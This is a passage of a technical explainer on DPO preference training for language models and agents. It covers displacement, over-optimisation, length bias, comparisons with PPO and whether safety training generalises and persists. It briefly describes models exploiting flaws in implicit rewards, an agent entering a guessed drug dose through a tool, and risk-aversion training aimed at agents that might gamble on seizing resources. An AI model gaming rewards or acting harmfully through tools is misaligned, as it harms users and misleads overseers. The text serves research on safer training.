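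**Filtering.** Removing similar pairs leaves the loss unchanged and needs only one pass of the model over the dataset. In the safety experiment, Razin and colleagues kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores, and refusal rates rose more than with an imitation term. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but keeping more lowered refusal rates again.

The obvious drawback is the loss of at least 85% of the data. For an agent, the discarded pairs may also be the important ones, since a refund of £50 and a refund of £500 differ by a single character. The score can't rank pairs of commands that differ only in their last token, because the model has the same hidden embeddings for both up to that point and the score is therefore always zero.

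Pipano and colleagues replace the KL divergence with a function that does not force probabilities down when the penalty is applied only to options in the data. In the resulting loss, SquaredPO, each option has its own $\beta$, equal to the usual value divided by $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. As an option becomes less likely, its $\beta$ rises, so further falls in its probability carry more weight. In tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they report less displacement than with DPO and competitive quality. The theory shows less than the name "displacement-resistant" suggests, because the new function removes one reason for the chosen option's probability to fall but does not guarantee that it rises.

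Viano and colleagues make the labels more informative by adding ratings of how much better the chosen option is, which give the margin a target value. But their losses still depend only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so the intended and displaced refund policies would also get equal losses. Cal-DPO, described in the survey by Liu and colleagues, adds a term that ties implicit rewards to the true rewards and keeps the probabilities of chosen options from falling.

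When there are only a few actions, the most direct solution is to add pairs that include the action gaining probability, such as a few dozen that compare escalation with a look-up.

### Over-optimisation

A policy can also get worse by moving too far in a direction that was good at first. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for ordinary RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, trained a second reward model on its labels, and optimised against the second model. With too much optimisation, the gold model's score, which stood for true quality, eventually fell.

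DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues' scaling study found the same pattern. They trained each model size with seven values of $\beta$ for one epoch, which is one pass through the data, and saved four checkpoints along the way. As the policies moved away from the reference, their win rates rose and then fell. A curve from the earlier work on RLHF fitted the results well:

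$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ is the win rate, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, so a developer with several checkpoints can estimate where further movement stops raising the win rate. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the fit is not strong evidence for this exact form.

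Runs with a low $\beta$ often performed best after only a quarter of an epoch. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference and began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest was more robust. IPO stayed closer to the reference than DPO at the same $\beta$ and deteriorated less, which is consistent with its finite target for each pair.

Rafailov and colleagues also plotted win rates against the fall in the chosen summaries' implicit rewards. Win rates again rose as these rewards began to fall, then dropped as the rewards fell further. The researchers attribute the later drop to the many policies that fit a limited set of comparisons equally well. In a small artificial task with a single preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

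It is therefore worth saving several checkpoints in the first quarter of an epoch and testing each on the task. A fixed limit on the KL divergence is less reliable. Verma suggests a limit of about 0.5 as a starting point for reinforcement-learning runs, but the intended refund policy already exceeds it.

### Growing length

If the chosen answers in a dataset tend to be longer than the rejected ones, the model can lower the loss by writing more. Suppose a model has a 1% probability of ending its answer after each token, and DPO halves that to 0.5%. For a chosen answer of 200 tokens and a rejected one of 100, this adds 0.50 to the difference between the log-ratios without any change in content.

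Rafailov and colleagues measured how much the implicit reward depends on length by using linear regression to predict each generated summary's log-ratio from its number of tokens. Length explained more of the variation in small models than in large ones, and more when $\beta$ kept the policy close to the reference. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or one kept close to the reference, relies on the simplest feature that distinguishes preferred summaries from rejected ones.

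Adding a length penalty to the loss did not solve the wider problem. The 2.8-billion-parameter model still got worse at high KL divergences, and at low ones it did worse than without the penalty.

Beam search can expose a length bias that ordinary sampling does not. It keeps several of the most probable partial outputs at each step and returns the most probable complete one. *From r to Q* shows that, for the optimal policy, searching for the most probable output is equivalent to searching for high reward. In tests on 256 posts, a search with five beams improved the win rates of DPO models by 10–15%. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rates fell, even though GPT-4, the judge, tends to favour longer summaries. Developers can therefore use a wider search as a stress test. If it gives longer and worse outputs, the implicit reward has flaws that further training might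 exploit.

### Broken commands and unfamiliar states

A slightly garbled sentence from a chat model is still understandable, but an agent's command may fail if it omits a bracket. If every command contains 40 tokens of fixed syntax, each with a probability of 0.999, about 96% of commands are well formed. If training lowers each of these probabilities to 0.99, the share falls to about 67%. The fall in probability is the same for the chosen and the rejected command, so it cancels in the margin and the loss does not change.

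Verma recommends tracking the share of outputs that the software cannot parse, and advises against starting DPO until the fine-tuned agent reliably produces valid tool calls on its own. Checking the probabilities of recorded commands is not enough, because the model is given the correct earlier tokens at every position, while in real use it has to continue from its own output, including any errors.

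The fault can also be in the software around the model. If the server requires a different command format from the one used in training, every tool call fails even though the model is working as trained. Running the reference model through the same server shows whether the fault is in the software or the trained model.

The effects of small error rates also accumulate over a long task. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 2% chance of making a mistake that leads to a state unlike any in the data, and that it never returns to familiar states. On average, it spends about 9% of a ten-step task in unfamiliar states, and 36% of a 50-step task. This problem cannot be detected with held-out preference pairs, because they come from the same states as the training data.

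Liu and colleagues say that DMPO, which penalises changes in how often an agent visits each state and action, reduces these compounding errors. But its loss also uses only states from the recorded attempts. A more direct test is to start the agent just after a deliberate mistake, such as opening the wrong customer's record, and measure how often it recovers. Failed recoveries can then supply new preference pairs.

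### Diagnosing a run

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The first loss is not 0.693 | The policy and reference differ, or the code scores them differently | Compare their log-probabilities on one batch |
| The margin grows while chosen and rejected options both become rarer | Displacement, or the expected fall after fine-tuning on chosen options | Generate outputs in the training states and see which have gained |
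| An action outside the pairs becomes common | The loss does not limit it | Add comparisons with that action and retrain |
| Refusals drop after safety training | Many pairs contain two similar refusals | Train only on pairs with one refusal and one unsafe answer |
| The margin never levels off | The labels are unanimous | Collect several labels for a sample of pairs, or try IPO |
| Ranking accuracy improves but task success falls | Over-optimisation | Test early checkpoints and a higher β |
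| Outputs keep getting longer | The chosen options are longer than the rejected ones, or β is too low | Retrain on pairs of equal length |
| More commands fail to parse | Syntax tokens have lost probability, or the server expects another format | Run the reference model through the same server |
| The agent invents tool results | The loss includes text from the environment | Decode one example and inspect its mask |
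| The agent does well on held-out pairs but fails long tasks | Mistakes lead to states absent from the data | Start attempts just after a deliberate mistake |

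## Judging the trained policy against imitation and reinforcement learning

A model that improves after DPO may have learned from the comparisons, or it may only have benefited from more training on good examples. In the refund example, DPO raises the probability of looking up the order from 0.30 to 0.83. Training the agent only to imitate the chosen action in each pair would raise it to 0.80. The rejected actions therefore added little, but comparing the DPO agent only with the original one would not show this.

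### What a fair comparison needs

Each method should start from the same model, use the same preference data and get the same number of trial runs for tuning. The imitation baseline should also get any extras the DPO run gets, such as additional demonstrations or reworded prompts. If reinforcement learning can call a simulator or a program that checks answers, the comparison should count those calls.

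Detecting a small difference between agents takes many test tasks. If two agents each succeed on about 80% of tasks, it takes about 1,400 test tasks per agent for a three-percentage-point difference to reach twice its standard error. More tasks don't reduce the variation between training runs, so the shop also needs several runs with different random seeds.

The trained policy should be scored on task success, not ranking accuracy. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three failed attempts to use DPO to make a small Brazilian-Portuguese model refuse harmful requests. In one, the training metrics were nearly perfect, but the model refused none of 16 held-out requests when it wrote its own answers. The test is small, but zero refusals make a true refusal rate above about 17% unlikely.

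### The 2023 experiments

The original paper compared DPO with PPO on three tasks. In the first, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs and also served as the true reward, so they could measure exactly how much reward each policy earned at a given KL divergence from the reference. They did 22 training runs across the methods, varying the penalty settings, and tested each policy every 100 steps. DPO earned the most reward at every KL divergence.

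DPO even beat a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's own scores. That version had the correct reward and the same objective as DPO, so it must have done worse because PPO optimised that objective less well. The experiment therefore shows that DPO was easier to optimise in this setting, but it doesn't rule out that PPO could have reached the same policies.

The second task was summarising Reddit posts with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person. At their best sampling temperatures, DPO won 61% of these comparisons and PPO won 57%. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate fell to about that of the untuned model, while DPO's was much steadier. Rafailov and colleagues had barely tuned $\beta$, so DPO might have done better with more tuning.

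When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54% of the time when the prompt asked for a concise summary, but only 47% of the time with a simpler prompt, so the prompt changed which method won. GPT-4 agreed with people on 67% of these comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other (65%).

When the same models summarised news articles instead of Reddit posts, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%. This was early evidence that DPO generalises to new inputs at least as well as PPO.

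The third task was dialogue, where DPO did about as well as sampling 128 answers and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. This task did not provide a proper comparison with PPO, because Rafailov and colleagues used a publicly available PPO model and could not find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the base model.

### PPO with more tuning

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, suspected that PPO had done badly in such comparisons because of how researchers ran it. They tested this on APPS, a set of programming problems, with a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model. The figures are the percentage of introductory problems that at least one of five generated programs solved:

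| Training | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.6 |
| PPO, basic version | 18.0 |
| With normalised advantages | 38.1 |
| With larger batches as well | 42.3 |
| With a slowly updated reference as well | 44.4 |

A version of DPO that collected new pairs from the model solved 34.2%. This was far more than the basic version of PPO solved in Xu and colleagues' tests but far less than the tuned version did, so which method came out ahead depended on how PPO was set up.

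Their other results also favoured PPO. The dialogue score comes from a reward model that they did not use in training, and helpfulness is relative to a published model. The DPO column for safety includes extra fine-tuning on safe answers and a filtered dataset:

| Test | Imitation | DPO | DPO with new pairs | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue score | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safe answers (%) | 52.1 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
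| Helpfulness in the safety test | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | 1.69 |
| CodeContests problems solved (%) | 15.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

On CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code and solved nothing. This looks like a severe case of the falling probabilities that affect DPO when few outputs are correct. Xu and colleagues used the original loss, which has no imitation term to keep the probability of valid programs from falling, so a stronger version of DPO might have avoided this failure.

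The dialogue result is closer: GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers to those of DPO trained on new pairs in 36% of comparisons, preferred DPO's in 28% and judged the rest ties. PPO had no advantage over imitation with the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, which solved 29.4% of introductory problems after PPO and 30.0% after imitation.

The starting model mattered as much as the algorithm. In the safety test, the DPO-trained model gave safe answers 55.4% of the time when training started from a general instruction-following model. Fine-tuning that starting model on safe answers first raised the figure to 71.8%, and removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%.

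No method is consistently best for agents either. *Agentic-DPO* roughly matched GRPO on customer-service tasks. Contrastive preference learning beat offline reinforcement learning in its developers' tests but mostly did worse than it in a later study.

### What a fixed dataset leaves out

DPO and PPO can start from the same preference pairs, so it is not obvious why one should do better. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that fitting a reward model to the pairs can lose information but not add any, and that sampling from the policy adds none either. They find most support for the explanation that recognising a good output is often easier than producing one. When this is so, a simple reward model can learn from the pairs to recognise good outputs, and reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that do well under such a simple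 model.

The search also covers outputs that appear in no preference pair and so don't enter DPO's loss, such as the displaced refund policy's escalations. Under PPO, the agent would generate escalations during training, the reward model would score them, and the KL penalty would include them.

This helps only if the reward model scores the new outputs sensibly. Comparisons of refunds and look-ups provide no information about escalation. If a reward model fitted to them scored escalation 1.76 points above a look-up, the best policy under the penalised objective at $\beta = 0.5$ would be that same displaced policy. Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can reach from a reward model fitted to the pairs also minimises the DPO loss, but that the DPO loss has other minimisers. In their example, one of these other policies gives 90% probability to an action that has zero probability under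 the reference. When the reference gives every action some probability, as in the refund example, this difference between PPO and DPO disappears, and any advantage of PPO has to come from how the reward model generalises.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, state the difference in terms of coverage, which is how well the data represent the outputs a policy might produce. They assume that the pairs come from the reference policy. DPO is then sure to approach the best policy only if some constant $C$ satisfies

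$$\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)} \le C$$

for every action and every possible policy. A policy can put all its probability on one action, so each action needs a reference probability of at least $1/C$. Reinforcement learning needs the bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference, because it measures that divergence on its own samples and can stay within the limit.

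If an action has a reference probability of 0.001, DPO's condition requires $C$ to be at least 1,000. But a policy whose KL divergence from the reference is at most 0.63, the figure for the intended refund policy, can give this action a probability of at most about 15%, so a bound of about 150 is enough. Song and colleagues show that without a limit on this divergence, a policy trained with DPO on incomplete data can have an infinite KL divergence from the reference.

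Song and colleagues' remedy keeps the DPO loss on the recorded pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from outputs that the policy generates during training. These outputs need no labels. The intended and displaced refund policies have the same DPO loss, but the intended one has a lower KL penalty because it stays closer to the reference. Song and colleagues report that the method, which they call HyPO, beat DPO on summarisation and general chat. It is unrelated to another method called HyPO, which changes the reference term in the loss.

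### When the two methods should agree

The fullest theoretical comparison so far is by Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They suppose unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and judge each method by the true reward minus the KL penalty. The result then depends on what each network can represent:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
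|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | Reward-model training is at least as good | Either can be better |

DPO is at a disadvantage when the policy network is weaker than the reward model. This is the case in the three-response example from Gopalan and colleagues, where DPO lowered the average reward. Two-stage training avoids that failure because it first learns the true reward and then finds the best policy available.

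Policies are more likely than reward models to be too limited, because they have more to represent. In the refund example, the reward depends only on the outcome and the small penalty for a look-up. The policy's first choice has to reflect $Q^*$, which also depends on the cloned agent's tendency to give a refund regardless of what the record shows.

This also affects how many pairs each method needs. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token outputs in which the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ pairs, a suitable method can learn the reward model with an error of order $(k\log d)/n$, while the error of DPO's implicit reward is at least of order $d/n$. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, $k\log d$ is about 345, compared with 1,000 for $d$. The formulas leave out constants, so this is only a rough guide to how much more data DPO would need.

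Experiments with GPT-2-large tested the theory, using another model as the true reward. Reinforcement learning with the true reward beat online DPO when half of the policy's layers were frozen, but online DPO did better when the reward model was restricted instead. In a separate test with between 1,000 and 9,000 preference pairs, an ordinary reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did, particularly when pairs were scarce. The experiments confirm the directions that the theory predicts, but GPT-2-large has 774 million parameters, so they don't establish how large the gap would be in a current model.

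Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's success in 2023 to the weak reward model that PPO had to use. That can't be the whole explanation, because on film reviews DPO also beat the PPO runs that used the true reward. PPO's settings had a large effect in Xu and colleagues' tests, which suggests that poor optimisation was also a cause.

### Fresh pairs and their cost

A developer can fill some of the gaps in a fixed dataset by sampling new outputs from the trained policy, labelling them and running DPO again. If the refund agent now escalates 91% of cases, about 15% of sampled pairs will contain one look-up and one escalation, a comparison that was missing from the original data. If judges prefer the look-up, the next round will correct the fault.

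In about 83% of the sampled pairs, both attempts would be escalations, and the agent would learn nothing from them. Collecting 100 useful comparisons would therefore take roughly 680 pairs of attempts, and in a long task each attempt may involve dozens of tool calls.

In Xu and colleagues' safety test, the share of safe answers rose from 86.7% after one round of new pairs to 99.7% after two and 99.9% after three. A reward model labelled the pairs, as in RLHF. Repeated DPO avoids PPO's value network, but the reward model and repeated sampling remove most of the simplicity that made DPO attractive. Human judges could replace the reward model, but they would have to label new pairs every round.

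Unlike new pairs, the old pairs may also contain rejected outputs that the model would hardly ever write, and training on these sets off the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives this as a reason why DPO on pairs from other models often does worse than DPO on the model's own outputs. It proposes raising the probability of the rejected outputs before DPO starts, so that lowering it again has a useful effect. This needs no new labels, but it temporarily makes the model more likely to produce the outputs that judges rejected.

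Training on new pairs does not always bring DPO up to the level of imitation. For programming problems, Xu and colleagues sampled five programs per problem and labelled them with tests, which are almost perfectly accurate. When all five failed, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen program. Repeated DPO still did worse than imitation with all three sizes of Code Llama.

Shi and colleagues prove that even a carefully designed sampler can't always compensate for a limited policy. Their sampler draws some pairs of outputs from the current policy. In the other pairs, one output comes from a version of the policy that exaggerates its differences from the reference, and the other from a version closer to the reference. If the policy can represent the optimum, the sampler makes online DPO's gradient approximate that of the true objective. The approximation gets worse as the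 rewards grow, and in their experiments reinforcement learning gained a clear advantage as they raised the reward scale from 0.4 to 4.

### New stakes, formats and requests

A policy that does well on held-out tasks may still have learned a preference that applies only to tasks like those in training. Several recent studies test this with choices that matter for safety. One group of studies concerns risk aversion, on the theory that an AI agent with harmful goals would be less dangerous if it preferred a modest, reliable payment to a gamble on seizing much more.

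*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) defines the target with a utility function, $u(x) = -e^{-0.01x}$, where $x$ is in dollars. An agent with this utility values a 50% chance of \$100 at about \$38, so it would prefer a sure \$40. But it would choose a 75% chance of \$600 over a sure \$5. The training therefore has to teach a degree of caution rather than a habit of always choosing the safe option.

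In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, training on low-stakes choices raised how often a model chose the safe, cooperative option from 2.45% to about 46% with DPO and 65% with imitation. The preference also carried over in part to choices about computing time, lives saved and a user's money.

Dhoot and colleagues then used new test formats to compare DPO on 600 pairs and imitation of 1,000 worked answers with character training, in which a model learns to act as it would with a written description of its character in the prompt. In the new formats, the decision was part of a larger piece of work, the model had to make a tool call, words such as "likely" replaced probabilities, or the model divided a budget freely.

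On two Qwen models, the best character-trained version chose correctly in 90% and 95% of cases, while DPO and the imitation methods scored between 46% and 57%. On two Gemma models, DPO and imitation as a group did as well as character training or better. Without the menu of options, models trained with DPO or imitation often still answered in the format of their training data and staked the whole budget on the gamble.

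The comparison favours character training in two ways. Dhoot and colleagues report the result for the best of 12 written descriptions. They also trained on varied, open-ended situations, whereas the DPO pairs all had the format of the benchmark. Pairs in many formats might have closed much of the gap. Imitation on the same narrow data had similar trouble, so the problem probably lies more in the data than in the DPO loss.

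Refusals transfer unevenly too. *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) describes using DPO to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on harmful prompts about different demographic groups. The rejected answers were the model's own unsafe ones, and the chosen answers were refusals by Google's Gemini. With one group left out of training, the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 32% to 73%. With one style of attack left out, it rose from 6% to 39% on that style. A test like this should also include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

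### Whether the change lasts

Training a model for one purpose can undo what it learned for another. Plaut (2026) tested this in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, using ToolEmu, a set of 144 simulated tasks in which an agent can cause harm through its tool calls. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's diabetes drug without saying how much. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model guessed a dose and entered it in the record. After safety training with DPO, it asked the user for the dose.

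Plaut trained four open models on pairs of whole attempts, first for safety and then for helpfulness, with three random seeds. Half the tasks were for training and half for testing. Two language models acted as judges, and Plaut always tested an agent with the judge that had not labelled its training pairs, to check that the agent had not just learned one judge's quirks. The measure of persistence was

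$$\frac{\text{safety after both stages} - \text{safety after helpfulness training only}}{\text{safety after safety training only} - \text{safety after helpfulness training only}}$$

A value of 1 means helpfulness training undid none of the safety gain, and 0 means it undid all of it. The average was 0.84 at both values of $\beta$ tested. When the order was reversed, safety training undid almost all of the helpfulness gain.

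Plaut argues that using the safety-trained model as the second stage's reference does not explain the result, because the first stage had the same kind of penalty for departing from its reference and still changed the model much more. The helpfulness training may simply have been ineffective. The experiment covers one benchmark and models well behind the best. It took about 400 days of processor time, which shows how much computation repeated runs require for agents.

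Safety and helpfulness moved in opposite directions across all the training set-ups. Training on both at once led to the same trade-off, although the data included attempts that did well on both, such as gathering information with a tool before acting. The refund agent's look-up is an action of this kind. Plaut had fewer preference pairs for the combined training, which may be why the models did not learn to act this way.

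These results show only that DPO makes a behaviour less likely, not that it removes it. After training, the refund agent still issues a refund immediately with a probability of 0.10. Over 20 similar requests, it has an 88% chance of doing so at least once. The shop would not want to remove the agent's ability to issue refunds, because the same command is correct once the agent has found a valid purchase.

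For a behaviour that is never acceptable, the evidence suggests that training suppresses it rather than removing it. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, 61% of attacks in the style missing from the Llama model's training still succeeded. Plaut also cites studies in which a small number of harmful examples undid the safety training of chat models, and others in which harmless data weakened it. These studies concern safety training in general, so they don't show how much DPO contributed. A more direct test would train the DPO model on a few examples of the unwanted behaviour, and do the same with a similar model that had never learned it. If the DPO model picked up the behaviour much faster than the other model, its earlier training had left much of the behaviour in place.

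### Who uses DPO now

In 2024, Xu and colleagues noted that ChatGPT and Claude were trained using PPO with a reward model, while many of the best results on academic benchmarks came from DPO. Meta had used DPO for Llama 3, so the method was not limited to small projects.

DPO is also available as a service, which customers can use without access to the model's parameters or a reward model. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used OpenAI's DPO interface to adapt GPT-4.1 mini to particular points of view. The training data were 438 preference pairs, made from 219 questions with the two answer options in both orders, and training ran for three passes at $\beta$ values from 0.05 to 2. Other recent projects, including Plaut's, apply DPO to open models through small adapters.

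These examples show that DPO is used to adapt finished models to a narrower purpose, but not how much the developers of the largest current models rely on it.
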